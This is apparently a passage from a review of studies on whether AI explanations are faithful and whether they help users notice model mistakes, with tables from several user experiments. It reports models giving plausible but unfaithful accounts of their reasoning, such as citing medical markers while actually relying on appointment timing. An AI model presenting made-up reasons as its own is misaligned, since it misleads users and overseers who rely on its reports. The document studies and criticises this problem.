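One example shows why the task is so hard. A model working out how far a man runs each week wrote, "Each sprint is 60 meters." That step depended on an earlier sentence, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model instead wrote a question about what it should find first. A reader would naturally connect the step with a different sentence, the one that gives the length of a sprint.

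A reader could fail this test and still understand the main argument, because deleting a filler phrase, as in this example, may change what the model writes next without changing how it reaches the answer. Still, the result shows that people can't work out how a model uses its own text just by reading it.

### Does every user need a faithful explanation?

Agarwal and colleagues argue that whether an explanation needs to be faithful depends on its use. A student who asks for the value of 5! needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, even if the model had memorised the answer. But an unfaithful explanation can mislead a doctor. In their example, a model's explanation attributes its prediction of epilepsy to the patient's white blood cell count and serotonin level, when the model actually relies on the number of days since the last appointment. The stated reasons agree with medical knowledge, so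 the doctor accepts the prediction without looking further.

Others hold that any account presented as the model's reasons must be faithful, whoever reads it. Han and colleagues write that users should establish that an explanation is faithful before they interpret anything else in it. Levy and colleagues argue that nobody should take reasoning text at face value. Agarwal and colleagues themselves cite Liao and Vaughan's view that a good explanation must be understandable, useful and at least relatively faithful.

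The experiments support what Agarwal and colleagues say about the doctor. The doctors reading X-rays put extra trust in a classifier whose highlight matched their knowledge, even when they had a score indicating that they should ignore it. Expertise doesn't protect people from a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and may make them easier to convince.

The student example is less persuasive because the multiplication explains the mathematics, not how the model got its answer. Faithfulness matters to the student only if the product presents the multiplication as the model's method. A student who believes this may expect the model to be just as reliable for 23!, but a model that had memorised only small factorials would get it wrong.

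The reader's occupation is therefore a poor way to decide whether an explanation must be faithful. A doctor revising anatomy can use a good textbook explanation from a chatbot, while a student who wants to contest a computer-marked exam needs to know what actually lowered the grade. A sensible rule is to require faithfulness whenever an explanation is presented as the model's reasons, and to label everything else as a worked solution or background information. None of these experiments tested whether users would notice such a label.

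However, it is unrealistic to expect users to establish faithfulness themselves. The law students couldn't do it from the rules they saw, and the doctors didn't make full use of a score that did it for them. The developer should therefore run the tests and withhold explanations that fail, since a printed warning may not be enough. Withholding them may not reduce trust much. In the tweet experiment, people trusted the most accurate classifier more when it showed no highlights.

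## Do explanations help lay users notice a model's mistakes?

People who can't tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one might still use explanations to catch wrong answers. Researchers call this goal appropriate reliance, which means accepting a model's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to fall short of it, overreliance (accepting a wrong answer) and underreliance (rejecting a right one).

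More trust in a model, or more agreement with it, is not evidence of appropriate reliance. Suppose people judge 100 answers, of which 50 are right and 50 are wrong (the numbers are invented):

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 25 | 55 | 55 |
| A persuasive explanation | 40 | 35 | 75 | 55 |
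| An informative explanation | 35 | 15 | 50 | 70 |

The persuasive explanation leads people to accept ten more right answers and ten more wrong ones, so they agree with the model 20 more times but make no more correct decisions overall. When people see the informative explanation, they agree less often and make 15 more correct decisions.

Even the number of correct decisions can be misleading if the model is much better at the task than its users. If a model is right 90% of the time, a person who accepts all its answers will also be right 90% of the time, without noticing any mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this problem in earlier studies that had credited explanations with improving decisions. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with a model's help. The model alone scored 87.0%,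 so people would have done better to accept all its answers.

### Explanations that argue for the answer

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and models were about equally good. Some crowdworkers judged whether 50 reviews of beer or books were positive, and others answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The models were right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who had a model's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlights in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. Each condition had about 100 people.

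On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the model's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which was better than either people or the model alone. When they also saw highlights of the words supporting the model's label, they were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the model's answer and confidence in any of the three tasks.

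Explaining the model's answer helped people when the answer was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions it made them do worse when the answer was wrong. These two effects cancel out in the averages. On the book reviews, however, people did about 5% better on the model's mistakes with highlights than without. Most of those mistakes were easy for people to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to discount the model after seeing them. Participants found out after every review whether they had been right, but users of real products seldom get that feedback.

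A similar pattern appears with explanations from language models. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers from a fictitious chatbot called Theta, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. In the table, "accepted" means that the person gave the same answer as Theta. The last column is calculated from the other two:

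| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When participants saw only Theta's answers, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong and Theta's wrong answers tended to match what participants already believed. Adding explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

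Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied what happens when users can't check an answer themselves, in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high school graduates online, in five groups of 25, and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four of the answers were wrong.

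One group saw only the answer. A second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what commercial chatbots show. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was right. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | "False trust" |
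|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

(The paper's main text gives slightly different accuracy figures, such as 53.8% for the answer alone. The ones here come from its statistical appendix and fit the acceptance rates.)

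Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but their figures contradict this. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and it was highest in the group that saw no explanation. The share of wrong answers that users accepted is a more direct measure of overreliance, and it was nearly the same with the trace (54.0%) as without it (54.2%). Only the one-sided explanation raised it, by about four percentage points.

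People who saw the trace accepted right answers more often than people who saw only the answer. The paper doesn't test this difference, because it compares the other groups only with the two-sided group. A simple test gives a p-value of about 0.03, but it treats all the judgements as independent even though each person made several. So the trace seems to have helped people a little, if at all.

The older conclusion that explanations persuade people whether or not the model is right may be slightly too pessimistic for language models. In Kim and colleagues' study, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4.6. With Palod and colleagues' one-sided explanations, the increases were 13.6 and 3.8 points. Plausibly, models can produce good arguments more easily for true answers than for false ones. But neither paper reports a significant difference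 between the two increases, and people in both studies still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

### Arguments on both sides

A one-sided explanation may persuade users to accept a wrong answer because it shows only the evidence for that answer. An obvious remedy is to show the evidence against it too. In the film review, a one-sided explanation highlights "wonderful", while a two-sided one also highlights "dull" in another colour. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues found that two-sided highlights did less harm than one-sided ones when the model was wrong, but in the main experiment they found no significant difference in overall accuracy.

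They also tried an adaptive version, which added the second side only when the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, as intended, but they didn't become significantly more accurate overall. One likely reason is that a person who rejects the model's answer to a four-option logic question still has to find the right one.

Participants in the study by Palod and colleagues only had to accept or reject the model's answer, so doubting an answer was enough reason to reject it. Those who saw two-sided explanations accepted the fewest wrong answers (46.9%). Two comparisons were statistically significant. The two-sided group made more correct judgements than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032) and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw a one-sided explanation (p = 0.017).

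This evidence is promising but far from conclusive. These were two of twelve such comparisons, and neither would remain statistically significant after correcting for that number. In a simpler analysis in the same appendix, the gain in correct judgements over the answer alone is 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of −2.6 to 17.0. The interval for the difference in wrong answers accepted between one-sided and two-sided explanations also includes zero.

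Two-sided explanations may help partly by making users trust the model less in general. Compared with one-sided explanations, they reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11 percentage points, but also reduced acceptance of right answers by 6. This may be because some of the reasons given against an answer would fit almost any calculation. In the paper's published example, the model has solved an integral correctly, and the reasons against its answer are slips that somebody could have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half. Palod and colleagues don't report how often the reasons against a *wrong* answer identified the actual mistake, which would be more useful to know.

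People may be less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contains a contradiction, but in a study by Kim and colleagues, most still accepted it. Three of the study's twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half of them in Brazil. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictory explanations covered only three questions, so some of the difference may be due to the questions themselves.

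### Sources and evidence

Sources helped people reject wrong answers more than explanations did. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding source links to an answer with no explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation as well cancelled most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

Some chatbots may still be better off keeping their explanations, because half of Theta's answers were wrong and most products do better than that. If a chatbot were right 90% of the time and people reacted to its answers as they did to Theta's, they would make the correct decision in 74% of cases with an explanation and sources, 69% with sources alone and 63% with the bare answer. Adding an explanation to the sources would therefore improve decisions overall, even though people would catch fewer mistakes than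 with sources alone. The developer of a medical chatbot might reasonably care more about catching mistakes.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, and participants opened one in only 22 to 28% of cases. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. People who check links are probably more careful in general, so the links may account for only part of the difference. The links were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, and chatbots don't always provide links like that.

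In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) made checking easier by putting the evidence on the same screen. They asked 208 people to imagine working as fact-checkers. For each of eight claims, participants saw a language model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could click to open the two documents behind the verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

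A third of the participants saw an ordinary explanation of the model's verdict. Another third saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, generated with CLUE, which builds explanations from pairs of agreeing or conflicting phrases. The rest saw only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the certainty.

| Explanation | Correct verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | People who opened all the evidence |
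|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

In a thesis that includes the published version of this study, Sun predicted that explanations of uncertainty would reduce overreliance. The results were in that direction, but the type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. The main benefit of the explanations was that people needed to read somewhat less.

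Some participants found the uncertainty explanations hard to follow, and one called them "very contradictory and confused". For a claim that windmills never generate as much energy as it took to build them, for example, one explanation cited a whole sentence as a reason for more certainty, then cited part of the same sentence as a reason for less. It also quoted the fragment "expended to" as evidence.

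Participants in this study used wrong verdicts about half as often as correct ones, a much better result than in the experiments by Kim and colleagues or Palod and colleagues. Warren and colleagues attribute this to the evidence participants were shown. That's plausible, since participants said they used the evidence more than any other information, but the study had no comparison group without it. The answer options may also have helped, because people with a vague doubt who might hesitate to declare the model wrong could choose "do more research" instead. However, someone could avoid every mistake by always choosing that option, without learning anything from the model.

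People relied more on verdicts with a high certainty score, using 62.6% of them compared with 46.5% of those with a low score. In this experiment, the score didn't indicate whether a verdict was right, because the researchers had made half of the verdicts at each level wrong. A confidence score can help in a real product, but only if the model is right more often when the score is high.

Participants who reported more trust in the system also used more of its verdicts (a correlation of 0.43) and relied less on the evidence (−0.29). They filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so their trust could result from how they had used the system. The paper also reports negative correlations between trust and use of the verdicts within each of the three groups. These and the positive overall correlation can't both be right, because the groups hardly differed in average trust or use.

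A system could also tell users directly what is wrong with an answer. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents and writes its answer from them. Crowdworkers saw pairs of answers to the same question, one deliberately worse, and were asked which they trusted more. They then saw the same pair again with explanations. The worse answer might carry a note that it "has no traceable origin" or that it covers only one aspect of the topic.

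People chose the better answer much more often with the explanations (165 of 300 cases) than without them (84 of 300). But the explanations made it almost explicit which answer was worse, and people still didn't choose the better one in 135 cases. Their comments suggest that they often liked the worse answer because it was clearer or more practical. For questions of taste, such as the best Marvel film, several people didn't care about sources.

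The study had only 21 participants, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 judgements. Everyone saw each pair of answers without explanations first, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The result is also more about recognising weak answers than catching mistakes, because the worse answer was not necessarily false.

### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people often rely too much on a model because they choose to save effort. When checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will do neither and accept the model's answer. But an explanation that points to the right paragraph of a 40-page contract might save them an hour.

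In five experiments, a total of 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that suggested an exit, sometimes the wrong one. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On hard mazes, which took real effort to solve alone, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to understand. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned more money for correct answers.

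Anyone can check a route through a maze by following it with a finger, but few real explanations are that easy to check. The participants who read R1's reasoning had no way to check most of it. A link to a source lets people check a claim, but they have to click it and do some reading. The evidence on Warren and colleagues' screen took less effort to check, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but the pattern is what Vasconcelos and colleagues would expect.

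Developers can also get people to think before they accept an answer, for example by making them wait for the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which such "forcing functions" reduced overreliance, though they also made people accept fewer correct answers. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

In a study by Palod and colleagues, participants rated one-sided explanations helpful 83% of the time and two-sided ones 72%, yet they accepted the most wrong answers with the one-sided explanations. A company that chooses explanations by asking users what they prefer may therefore pick ones that are worse at helping them notice mistakes.

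### Did faithfulness make a difference?

None of these studies measured whether the explanations were faithful, and none was designed to vary it:

| Study | Where the explanations came from |
|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | LIME highlights, or phrases and arguments that a person chose |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | A simulated AI, so there was no real model to be faithful to |
| Kim and colleagues | ChatGPT, which the researchers asked to justify an answer they supplied |
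| Palod and colleagues | R1's own reasoning, a summary of it, or arguments from another model |
| Warren and colleagues | The model that gave the verdicts, with small edits by the researchers |
| Łajewska and Balog | True statements about what each answer was based on or left out |

Two of the studies varied the faithfulness of their explanations by accident. In one, Bansal and colleagues replaced the LIME highlights in their adaptive version with phrases that a person had picked from the review. Those phrases could not have come from the model's calculations, but using them made no significant difference to people's accuracy. LIME's highlights may not have been very faithful either, so this is only a hint that faithfulness didn't matter to the participants.

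The other case is the one-sided explanation in the study by Palod and colleagues. DeepSeek V3 wrote this explanation, although R1 had produced the answer. Participants said V3's explanation helped them understand how the model reached its answer 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning trace. The trace isn't guaranteed to be faithful, but V3 had played no part in producing the answer.

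Users often assume that a model's explanation gives its real reasons. Kim and colleagues interviewed 16 people before their main experiment, and nine of them treated ChatGPT's responses as an at least somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Three people who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed.

The tweet experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues did vary faithfulness, and its rough figures suggest that faithful highlights led more people to the wrong label than random ones did. This can happen because a faithful explanation exposes a mistake only if the reason behind the mistake looks bad. A highlight on "ending" would expose the faulty classifier. But if the original classifier labeled "The ending would have been wonderful if I had stayed awake" as positive, a faithful highlight on "wonderful" would look like a good reason to a reader in a hurry.

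A proper test would pair each of a model's answers, both right and wrong, with two explanations, one that passes faithfulness tests and one that fails them. The two explanations would have to be equally plausible, since people may otherwise react only to odd wording. Researchers could then randomly assign people to see one kind of explanation and count how many right and wrong answers each group accepted.
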